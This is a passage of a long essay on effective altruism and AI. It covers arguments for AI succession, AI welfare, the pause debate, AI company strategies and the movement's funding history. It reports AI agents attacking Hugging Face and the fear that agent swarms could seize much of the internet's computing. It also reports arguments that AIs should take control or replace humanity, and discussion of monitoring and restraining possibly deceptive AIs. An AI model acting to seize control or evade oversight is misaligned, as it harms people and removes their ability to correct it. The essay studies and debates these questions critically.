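The scenario is possible, but the evidence that anyone at these companies would bring it about is weak. Someone's marriage is little evidence of what they think about extinction, and effective altruists have paid for much of the work on preventing it. Critch's percentages are one researcher's guess. Hendrycks acknowledges that Davidson was comparing rule by AI with rule by a single human, not with democracy, and that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction. But he does show that some thinkers close to the industry want to give AIs a great deal of power, which most of the public has never agreed to.

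That complaint gained force in November 2026, when Axios reported that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. The sources included executives who disagreed with this view, and surrendering some decisions is much less drastic than extinction. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to give up their free will to AI, and said that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* replies that a democratic process would start with the question of whether to build the technology at all.

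*Being Against Handoverism*, a blog post from December 2026, reports that the AI safety researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak also reject handing control to AIs. Barak wants people to stay in charge by using AI systems to monitor other AI systems, but thinks this will fail on the present path. The post concludes that the AI companies' only workable alternative to a handover is not to build superintelligence. If so, AIs could end up in charge even if hardly anyone at the companies wants that.

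Hendrycks proposes Eigenism, a moral theory in which people should weigh others' welfare by how closely connected they are to them. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* objects that, on his own illustrative figures, each person should count themselves about 360 billion times as much as a foreign stranger. One person's enjoyment of a meal would then matter more than feeding everyone in India. Eigenism also gives less weight to anyone who has copies, so it might permit destroying the Earth if an identical planet existed elsewhere. People can reject succession without accepting Eigenism, and utilitarians have their own reasons to do so.

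### Whether AIs would create a good future

The most important of those reasons is that an unaligned AI may not create much welfare. Barnett, the Mechanize co-founder, disputes this. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a 2024 forum post, he suggests that many effective altruists picture such an AI as a machine that turns everything into paperclips. In the discussion that followed, he argued that AIs will learn from human writing and so will probably share many human moral concepts. He says that consciousness doesn't seem rare and that most humans aren't utilitarians either. He also thinks companies would build conscious AI workers, aligned or not, if these were more efficient.

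*Losing the Future*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the main argument on the other side. The distant future will probably contain happiness only if something powerful wants it to. Humans would presumably choose a future with consciousness, joy and people who care about one another. An AI without that wish would create happy minds only if they were the best means to some other goal, which they probably would not be.

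A commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* similarly expected that people trying to create good lives would produce nearly all future value, and that AIs doing economic work would produce very little. Barnett replied, correctly, that an AI that makes itself happy for selfish reasons adds as much welfare as one that makes another AI happy. But the commenter thought current training was more likely to make AIs want particular outcomes than pleasant experiences.

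Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, proposed a simple model with a million possible sets of values that use human moral concepts, one of which is Shah's own. Humans and AIs each hold a random sample of these sets, except that the human sample is certain to include Shah's. The model can be illustrated with samples of 1,000 sets, where each set in a sample gets an equal share of the future. If humans control the future, Shah's values get one part in a thousand. If AIs control it, Shah's values have only a one in a thousand chance of being in the sample, so their expected share is one part in a million, which makes the human future a thousand times better by Shah's values.

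The model exaggerates the difference because it assigns no worth to values that are close to Shah's but not the same. But the same reasoning applies to a utilitarian, who knows that some humans are utilitarians and can only guess whether the AIs would be. If Barnett is right that AIs could run the future as well as people, it would be even better to design a successor carefully, with moral views that most people could accept. That would take time, so even a committed successionist has a reason to oppose an AI race.

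### AI welfare and the pace of development

Uncertainty about whether AIs can be conscious does not by itself defeat the successionist argument. Even if there is only a 1 per cent chance that they can, 10^38 possible AI lives have the same expected value as 10^36 conscious ones. But the uncertainty is a strong reason to wait, because replacement would be permanent, and if the AIs felt nothing, nobody would be left to notice the mistake. After a ten-year delay to study the question, almost all of the universe that is reachable now would still be reachable.

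AI welfare can also be a reason for speed, because if AIs will be happy, every year of delay means fewer happy lives. But companies might create millions of suffering minds before anyone knows how to recognise them. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2024) argues that if AIs merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and letting them endanger humanity. To make an AI safe, for example, developers might confine it, deceive it in tests, rewrite its values and shut it down, any of which would be a serious wrong if done to a person. A company can avoid the dilemma by not building systems that might be conscious, which is a reason to go slowly.

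In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, Barnett argues that anyone who treats AIs as property, rather than as they would treat a child, needs a better reason than that AIs aren't human. This is a fair demand, but the risk that an AI might kill everyone is such a reason, since people already restrain humans who pose smaller dangers.

MacAskill hopes that humans and AIs can bargain. In an interview Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he proposed giving AIs welfare standards, an income, and rewards for revealing that they are misaligned. Suppose an AI has an even chance of seizing a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars. If it values every dollar equally, nobody can buy it off for less than $500 trillion. An AI trained to dislike risk might settle for far less, much as having a lot to lose keeps most citizens of rich democracies from rebelling. But an AI can't sue a company that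 breaks its promise, and can't easily tell a real offer from a test.

### Viatopia

MacAskill also told Wiblin that people should aim for "viatopia", a state of society from which they can still steer towards something truly good, and not aim directly at a perfect future yet. He argued that philosophers' utopias soon look dystopian, and that today's best guess, including a galaxy of blissful AIs, probably contains errors that nobody can see. Making that guess permanent would lock in its errors. His model is the American Constitutional Convention, which established a way of making decisions and left later generations to experiment.

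Viatopia would need widely distributed power. MacAskill thinks any single ruler probably has the wrong moral views and is unlikely to improve them without equals to argue with. The same worry applies to a lone superintelligence. Adelstein also wants a near-best future but concludes that wise AIs should take control because they would judge better than humans. MacAskill's approach seems safer, because people can take advice from a wise AI without giving it power they could never take back.

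MacAskill's viatopia does not rule out AIs replacing humanity. A society might reflect for centuries and then freely choose to give way to AIs, but somebody would have to stop companies from making that choice first by launching a superintelligence. MacAskill also leaves open how much power AIs should have while society decides.

### A contented AI that does not share human values

Suppose an unaligned AI kills everyone and spreads through the Virgo Supercluster. It is conscious and content, but it has no interest in friendship, art or justice, and it copies itself only when a project needs more workers. Suppose also that 1 per cent of its computing power supports conscious minds, and that these minds get 1 per cent as much welfare from that power as minds designed to flourish would. Total welfare would then be a ten-thousandth of the best possible, equivalent to 10^34 flourishing lives at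 any one time.

That is vastly more than 10^23 biological humans, so a total utilitarian who was sure that humanity would never create digital minds would have to prefer the AI. But if humanity has even a 1 per cent chance of filling the supercluster with flourishing minds on purpose, its future is worth 10^36 lives in expectation, a hundred times as much as the AI's. Other views give other verdicts:

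| What matters | Verdict on the contented AI |
|---|---|
| Total welfare, if humans would never create digital minds | Better than a human future |
| Total welfare, if humans might create them deliberately | Much worse than a human future |
| Variety of good experiences (MacAskill and Tarsney's saturation view) | Worth little, since the copies soon saturate their one kind of contentment |
| People who exist or will exist anyway | Terrible, because more than eight billion people die |
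| Intelligence and energy use (Verdon's measure) | A success |

The utilitarian verdicts also depend on how to count copies. The AI's future has some claim to be good if a trillion identical, contented workers count as a trillion lives, but if they count as one life, more than eight billion people have died and been replaced by a single contented mind.

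## Pause, slow down or build first: the dispute among effective altruists

Few effective altruists want AI to replace humanity, but those who fear it might do so disagree about how to prevent it. Some want governments to ban superintelligence and some want a pause. Others work at Anthropic, which builds some of the most powerful AI systems. Most of them agree about what is at stake but disagree about how hard alignment is and what rivals would do if a careful developer stopped.

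### Four strategies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for an indefinite ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so they can't choose exactly what a system will want. Nobody could correct a superintelligence that had the wrong goals, so humanity has to succeed the first time, and Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody is close to knowing how. They suggest making it illegal to keep more than eight of 2024's best AI chips without international monitoring.

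*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) draws on research at Yudkowsky's institute to outline a treaty banning the development of superintelligence. An international body would monitor AI development much as inspectors monitor nuclear programmes, and would forbid large training runs and restrict some research. The ban would last until people knew how to build a superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

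Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, thinks the way to get a pause is to campaign for it in public. Effective altruists had mostly preferred to advise officials privately or take jobs at AI companies. Elmore argued in 2023 that they should protest and appeal to ordinary voters, many of whom were already wary of AI, and that companies should have to show their systems are safe before building them. A protester can tell a company to stop more easily than an adviser who depends on its goodwill.

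MacAskill favours a much shorter pause. In *Idea* (MacAskill, 2026), he proposes that the United States commit in advance to pausing for one month at the start of an intelligence explosion. A panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, would decide when the explosion had begun. During the month, the United States would hold a convention to draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, space resources and the rights of digital minds, among other things. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

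MacAskill chose a month because he expects the United States to be more than a month ahead, so it could pause without losing its lead. Politicians would also find it easier to act at a definite moment than during a gradual acceleration, and they would have better AI advice than they have now. He admits that the plan wouldn't help if the explosion took only days or weeks, and that rivals could use the month to steal American models. A month would be enough to agree on rules, especially if diplomats had prepared drafts, but hardly enough to solve alignment. MacAskill describes the proposal as a work in progress and doesn't plan to develop it further.

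Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project envisions a longer slowdown. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that its first scenario, *AI 2027*, described how companies might automate AI research and set off an intelligence explosion. Its second, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes an international deal to slow down. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists the main criticisms, including that America would never do it, that China would never do it, that the plan is still too fast and that it is far too slow.

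Anthropic's strategy is to stay at the frontier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk from AI isn't fixed, but depends on how carefully people build it. He therefore thinks a careful company can make the whole industry safer by setting an example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When new employees tell him they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice.

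Amodei says the Race to the Top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. But Fortune (2026) describes a belief at the AI companies that they should get there first because no rival will act as responsibly. The two ideas are hard to separate in practice. Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

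### How AI companies came to ask for a slower pace

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading accelerationist until then, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare.

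A week after the disclosure, AI company employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, among them Dario Amodei and employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta. Signing did not require anyone to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the letter as a request for the means to slow down if that ever becomes necessary. This is more exact than CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), which presented it as a call to slow down. OpenAI endorsed the effort in a statement that Mowshowitz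 quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on the first stage of training Anthropic's models, resigned on 8 September. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that he had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI and said both were too intent on beating each other. His main worry, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post had more than 115 million views within about a day. He told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares in the company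 would have vested.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, confirmed Coxon's account of what people there believe. He put the chance of human extinction within a decade above one in ten, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, which he thought was trying its best, but he wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The Next Web calls the situation a trap because everyone involved seems to think the risk is real, but each company thinks that if it stopped, whoever worried least would take the lead.

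Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower AI progress for two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents might do. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

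His plan had three steps. Each company would admit independent evaluators with roughly the access of an employee, and Anthropic committed itself to this at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Altman promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed that a slower pace was needed, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Amodei wanted an exemption from competition law so that rivals could coordinate, while Altman saw no need to wait for one. (The White House later advocated similar steps.)

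In the second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed that American law should include:

1. Risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and publication of serious incidents.
2. Compulsory testing by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block models that pose an unacceptable risk.
3. Independent evaluators inside every frontier company.
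4. A waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve its successors, which a government agency could extend.
5. Power to stop companies from training or using models that reach dangerous levels of capability without matching safety and security.

He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would try a 14-day version of the waiting period. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others, but that small-scale research continued during the delay.

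In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which has its own model of how quickly AI will automate research and other work.

| Measure | Median delay in Lifland's estimate |
|---|---|
| Postponing one large training run by six weeks while research continues | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
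| A 14-day wait after training each new model | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it automates nearly all office work |
| A 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively |

The estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. The rows for waiting periods assume that companies apply the wait throughout the acceleration, and the last row assumes that it begins in January 2027. Even so, the ranking suggests that the two-week wait, if companies kept to it, would gain far more time than the six-week delay that made the headlines, because the wait restricts the use of new AI to build better AI.

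Supporters of a full stop were unimpressed. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had already compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing to 50. After the second essay, he raised the proposed speed to 85. He supposes that AI might need six more generations of Anthropic's models to reach the critical level once self-improvement takes off, in which case six 14-day waits would total 84 days.

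### The objections to a pause, then and now

In March 2023 an open letter called for AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That September the EA Forum held a debate on whether a pause was a good idea. Five objections to a pause from that debate still matter, though some remain more convincing than others.

One objection was that computing power would accumulate during a pause. If the amount available for training quadruples every year, developers could train a system with 16 times as much immediately after a two-year pause, and AI would leap ahead instead of improving in steps that people could adapt to. Advocates of a pause replied that the leap would only take AI to where it would have been without the pause, and that companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them. Governments could also limit how far each new system went beyond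 the last. The objection still applies to a pause that covers only large training runs. Research continues during such a pause, which is probably why Lifland thinks six weeks without a run would gain only a few days. That is a reason to restrict research too, and Lifland wants to limit the computing power that companies devote to AI research.

Another objection was that the lead would pass to less careful developers. If only American companies paused, China would catch up, and if the pause were voluntary, the companies that cared most about safety would be the ones to comply. Some participants replied that "the West" and "China" were not single actors, since companies rather than governments were building advanced AI. Most advocates also wanted a pause that bound everybody. The objection is still nearly as strong. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym,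 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that paused alone for a year would probably lose its lead.

Opponents of a pause also argued that safety research needs powerful models. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and produced mostly theory and small experiments. Much of what makes a system safer also makes it more capable, so stopping capabilities research might stop safety research too. Advocates replied that researchers could go on studying existing models during a pause. Some participants wanted a "surgical" pause, timed for when models were powerful enough to be useful for safety research but not yet dangerous.

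This objection has since become an argument for slowing down. Amodei says a pause made little sense in 2023 because models couldn't yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn an almost endless amount from today's models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that lessons from a system people can still switch off may not carry over to one they can't. That is a reason to doubt that two years would be enough, but it hardly supports taking less time.

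The enforcement objection applies mainly to a long ban. Algorithms keep improving, so the same computing power produces a more capable system each year. If the computing power needed to build a given system halved every year, a legal limit would have to fall to about a thousandth of its original level after ten years to keep forbidding that system. Inspectors who began with a few hundred data centres might end up searching offices and homes, and whoever controlled the inspectors would have great power. Advocates reply that countries have limited nuclear weapons without a world government, and that an unregulated race could give a few companies even more power.

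Scher acknowledges that it would be hard for inspectors to tell harmless computing from dangerous AI work. The tools the July letter asks for would help with this, and evaluators inside companies can already check more than an outsider could. These are good solutions for a pause of a few years among cooperating companies, but nobody has yet shown that they would work for decades, or against a government that wanted to cheat.

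Finally, Bostrom and others have worried that an early pause would use up political support, because voters might think it pointless and refuse another when the danger was real. Elmore replies that campaigners build support by asking for what they want, so the supply isn't fixed. Mowshowitz adds that if companies and governments don't prepare before they need to slow down, it will be too late. Under MacAskill's proposal, politicians would avoid the problem by committing now to a pause that starts later.

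It is much harder to argue that a pause would come too early now, in December 2026, that AI agents have attacked other companies and Anthropic's chief executive says AI is building its successors. Timing still matters to anyone who expects only one chance to pause, since a month used on today's models would not be available later. But people who want to wait for this reason should be able to say what evidence they are waiting for, as MacAskill does with his threshold.

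### What still divides them

In 2023 the two sides disagreed about whether slowing down would achieve anything. By the end of 2026 the head of one of the leading companies wanted legal limits on the pace of AI, and most of the dispute was about how much to slow down and whether to do it alone. Even Scott Alexander, a blogger who has defended staying in the race, says his first choice is a pause agreed by everyone, including governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that care most about alignment (reply quoted in Pace 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*).

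Amodei goes less far. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz points out that only the first of these reasons depends on others refusing to pause, and asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included everyone. Mowshowitz also finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or how the company would find out if it couldn't. Hubinger's statement makes those questions more pressing because he leads the work that would have to succeed for Anthropic to build AI safely.

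The most important remaining disagreement is probably over how much time alignment needs. Amodei thinks a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that the right choices could make it very small. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China. Lifland therefore wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that they are serious. The government would then try to negotiate an international deal. If China refused, Lifland would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

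By Amodei's own figures, the American lead of 6 to 12 months is too short for a slowdown of one or two years unless China slows down too. He wants tighter controls on chip exports and better protection against theft, which might lengthen the lead, and he supports talks with China. But if those measures failed, he would have to choose between slowing down and keeping the lead.

Irving, the former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Tom Reed in an interview recorded in June 2026 that the leading companies have broadly similar plans for controlling superintelligence. He thinks the plans could work, but he doesn't think anyone has a strong argument that they will. The lack of such an argument supports taking longer, but it also means no one can say with much confidence whether two years would be enough.

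The sides also disagree about what careful people should do if there is no agreement. In autumn 2026 Alexander criticised a position he called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Its supporters think companies worried about alignment should stop even if their rivals continue, and that employees of the worried companies should resign. Alexander wants people to work for a global pause but expects them to fail, so he also wants to preserve a fallback he calls Plan C. Under this plan, careful companies would build the largest lead they could, pause together just before AI became extremely dangerous, and use the lead to work on alignment. They would release their system at the last moment before the others caught up.

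In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz reports that Alexander puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent, and the chance that a really good version of Plan C would work at about 90 per cent. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks it is wild to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz is uncertain, but can easily see how the chance of catastrophe could exceed 90 per cent.

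A hypothetical example shows why those numbers matter. Suppose a global pause has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would give humanity a 95 per cent chance of survival. Suppose also that a campaign of resignations would raise the chance of a pause to 15 per cent, but would take careful people out of the companies and so lower the chance of survival by 2 percentage points if the race continues.

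| Chance of surviving a continued race without the campaign | Overall chance of survival without the campaign | With the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 77% | 76.3% |
| 10% | 18.5% | 21.1% |

People who agree about everything else should oppose the campaign if they think the companies will probably manage, and support it if they think the companies will almost certainly fail. Mowshowitz disputes the assumption that resignations do this much harm, and thinks they obviously help to raise the alarm. The attention Coxon received supports his view that resignations raise the alarm. Whether Coxon also influenced Amodei is less clear, since Amodei gave other reasons for his essay.

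Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects to Plan C on moral grounds. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, he recalls Alexander's earlier advice to prefer methods that work better for people who are right, such as honest debate, over methods that work equally well for anybody, such as violence. Racing for a lead is one of the methods that work for anybody. A Chinese laboratory that considers itself the responsible one could follow the same plan, and if everyone did, they would all race. Buterin thinks Plan C amounts in practice to the openly nationalist argument for American dominance. Alexander replied that he favours bargaining too, and accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree a pause. Buterin's objection is strongest against companies that race without first trying hard to reach an agreement. It is less useful to a company that has tried and failed, and whose rivals will carry on regardless.

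Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests how one company could test whether others would join a pause. The company would publicly stop training more capable models, move the staff involved to alignment and existing products, and invite other companies to join. If none did, it would resume training. The company could define the pause to suit its own organisation, which is easier than agreeing a definition with every rival.

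This plan is attractive because a failed attempt would do relatively little harm. Suppose a pause that others joined would lower the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, while one that nobody joined would raise it by half a point because the careful company had lost some of its lead. The attempt would then be worthwhile if the chance of others joining was above 0.5/(5 + 0.5), or about 9 per cent. A company only a few weeks ahead might lose more than this assumes, and a rival might pretend to join.

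Alexander prefers that companies promise to pause if the others do. Irving doubts that such promises are easier to obtain than a pause by one company. Each company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had stopped, and he thinks companies seldom act on such evidence.

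## Money, AI companies and the movement's independence

Effective altruists disagree about what a careful AI company should do, but they helped fund and staff two of the leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. They expected somebody to build powerful AI whatever they did, and wanted people who worried about it to be involved in building it. Critics now say the movement has become too close to these companies to restrain them.

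### The grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility for overseeing its work on safety and governance.

Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that it cared more about its partnership with OpenAI than about what the money would buy. It thought the few organisations at the frontier would largely determine how researchers worked on safety and how seriously others took it. It expected that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group working only on reducing risk. The foundation was willing to "invest a lot for a relatively small chance of very large impact", which reflects the usual longtermist reasoning about expected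 value.

It also disclosed that Karnofsky was then living with Dario Amodei and engaged to Daniela Amodei. Dario and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to the foundation.

In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, an early critic, Hoffman (2017), wrote that the grant was larger than all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman suspected that OpenAI wanted the endorsement more than the money. By giving so much, the foundation was vouching for OpenAI as a safety project.

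People still argue about whether the grant sped up AI. In a forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had looked through messages from the time and spoken to Karnofsky was effectively certain that OpenAI would have started without it. The commenter thought OpenAI would probably have raised money from investors and set up its for-profit company sooner. Another participant compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with a 1 per cent chance of a breakthrough each time. If so, an extra $30 million raises the chance of at least one breakthrough from 63 to 73 per cent for a laboratory that has $100 million, but makes almost no difference for one that has $1 billion. OpenAI's first donors had pledged up to $1 billion, so the money itself probably mattered little, provided they would have paid when asked.

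The board seat's effects are harder to establish. The first commenter said that Karnofsky had made room for safety concerns and urged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but acknowledged that it is difficult to prove what any board member changed. Legal duties may also prevent people from giving examples. But Open Philanthropy had itself proposed to ask whether the partnership produced "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", and a general account of encouragement doesn't answer that question.

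### Anthropic's founders and first investors

Seven OpenAI employees, led by the Amodeis, left and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), former employees say the group thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, and many were effective altruists.

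Important early investors in Anthropic also had ties to effective altruism. *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism* (2026), a hostile opinion column in Townhall, reports that Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the company's first major funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supports Open Philanthropy, also took part. According to the column, Alameda Research, a trading firm owned by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, later invested $500 million.

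Neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei identifies as an effective altruist. Dario said in 2023 that he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it", and Daniela said in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term and thought it outdated. Shultz finds this hard to believe, in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (2026). In 2010 Dario wrote a guest post for the charity evaluator GiveWell, which Karnofsky had co-founded, about whether $10,000 would do more good treating adults for tuberculosis or vaccinating children. Daniela and Karnofsky wrote on their 2017 wedding website that they were both excited about effective altruism.

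The siblings may have changed their minds, or they may like the movement's methods without wanting to belong to it. In judging how independent the movement is from Anthropic, who works there, who invested and who will receive the profits matter more than what the siblings call themselves.

### FTX

For several years, Bankman-Fried was the movement's best-known donor. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) recounts that William MacAskill had lunch with him in 2012 and persuaded him to "earn to give", which means taking a highly paid job to donate the income. Bankman-Fried worked at a trading firm and then at the Centre for Effective Altruism before he went into cryptocurrency and founded the exchange FTX.

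His FTX Future Fund gave more than $160 million to effective altruist causes in 2022. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, received $17.9 million of this, according to *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation by The Stanford Review, a student newspaper hostile to the movement. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and it emerged that Bankman-Fried had used customers' deposits to prop up Alameda. When a reporter asked him days later whether his talk of ethics had been mostly a front, he said "Yeah". In 2024 a court sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud.

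The movement had been growing steadily until the FTX scandal, which AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes as having badly damaged it. Most grant recipients could not have detected a fraud that professional investors had missed, but they could have worried more about relying on one man whose wealth depended on a single volatile business. FTX's bankruptcy administrators took over Alameda's Anthropic shares and sold them to repay creditors.

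### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Many people assumed that effective altruists on the board had done it to slow AI down, and the investor Vinod Khosla publicly blamed the movement. Two of the four directors who voted to dismiss him had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures. The other two were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive.

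OpenAI's board said it removed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had sent the other directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had not told the board about ChatGPT before its release and had several times given it inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for OpenAI and found a breakdown of trust. According to the summary OpenAI published, the board's decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

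Toner's account connects the dismissal with safety, because directors can't oversee safety if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them. But there is no good evidence that the board meant to stop or slow OpenAI's research. Sutskever also testified that the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend. This understandably fed suspicion, but the discussion was about what they might do after the dismissal, not why they had voted for it.

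More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days the company agreed to take Altman back. Toner and McCauley left the board. Many of the employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Whatever the directors' motives, the episode should discourage anyone who hopes to control an AI company through its board. The directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but they could not make the dismissal last when the company's staff and its largest investor opposed it.

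### The split over causes

Some effective altruists were taking jobs at AI companies, while others worried that the movement was losing interest in causes other than AI. The philosopher Richard Chappell, a supporter, told the news agency AFP in *Effective Altruism* that the movement's three big causes are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk. He called the last of these the most controversial.

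In 2025 the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which had previously promoted a wider range of causes, announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a forum post by an insider, complains of a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. In their view, the movement's ideas had pointed to the right problem and were no longer needed. The writer thinks this trend is dangerous if it goes too far.

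Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, by an outside critic, makes a harsher version of the complaint, with global poverty as the bait and fear of AI as the switch. The charge is unfair to people who changed priorities after thinking about the arguments, since the movement never promised to stay with one cause. It has more force if organisations recruit students by talking about malaria and then steer them towards AI.

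The movement's funding has shifted toward AI less than its discussions have. AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, reports that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. Wikipedia's *Open Philanthropy* puts the foundation's total grants at more than $4 billion by June 2025. On those figures, about 8 per cent of its grant money went to this research. The comparison is rough, because the AI safety figure may stop at an earlier date and probably leaves out much of the foundation's spending on AI policy.

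MacAskill described three possible futures for the movement in October 2025:

1. It fades away, having done its job, while AI safety carries on as a separate field. On many campuses, AI safety groups were already displacing effective altruist ones.
2. It returns to its original causes, above all global health, animal welfare and persuading people to give effectively.
3. It takes on the wider task of helping society through the arrival of AGI, while continuing its older work.

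MacAskill prefers the third. He wants more people to work on problems that AI safety researchers mostly neglect, such as the welfare of AI systems, the character developers give them, AI-assisted coups and the ownership of space. He suggests that about 15 per cent of effective altruists should make such problems their main work for now, rising to 30 per cent or more. He reasons partly that safety research no longer depends on altruism. A new technical researcher at some companies could earn about $1 million a year including shares, while a public campaigner earns far less and attracts more hatred.

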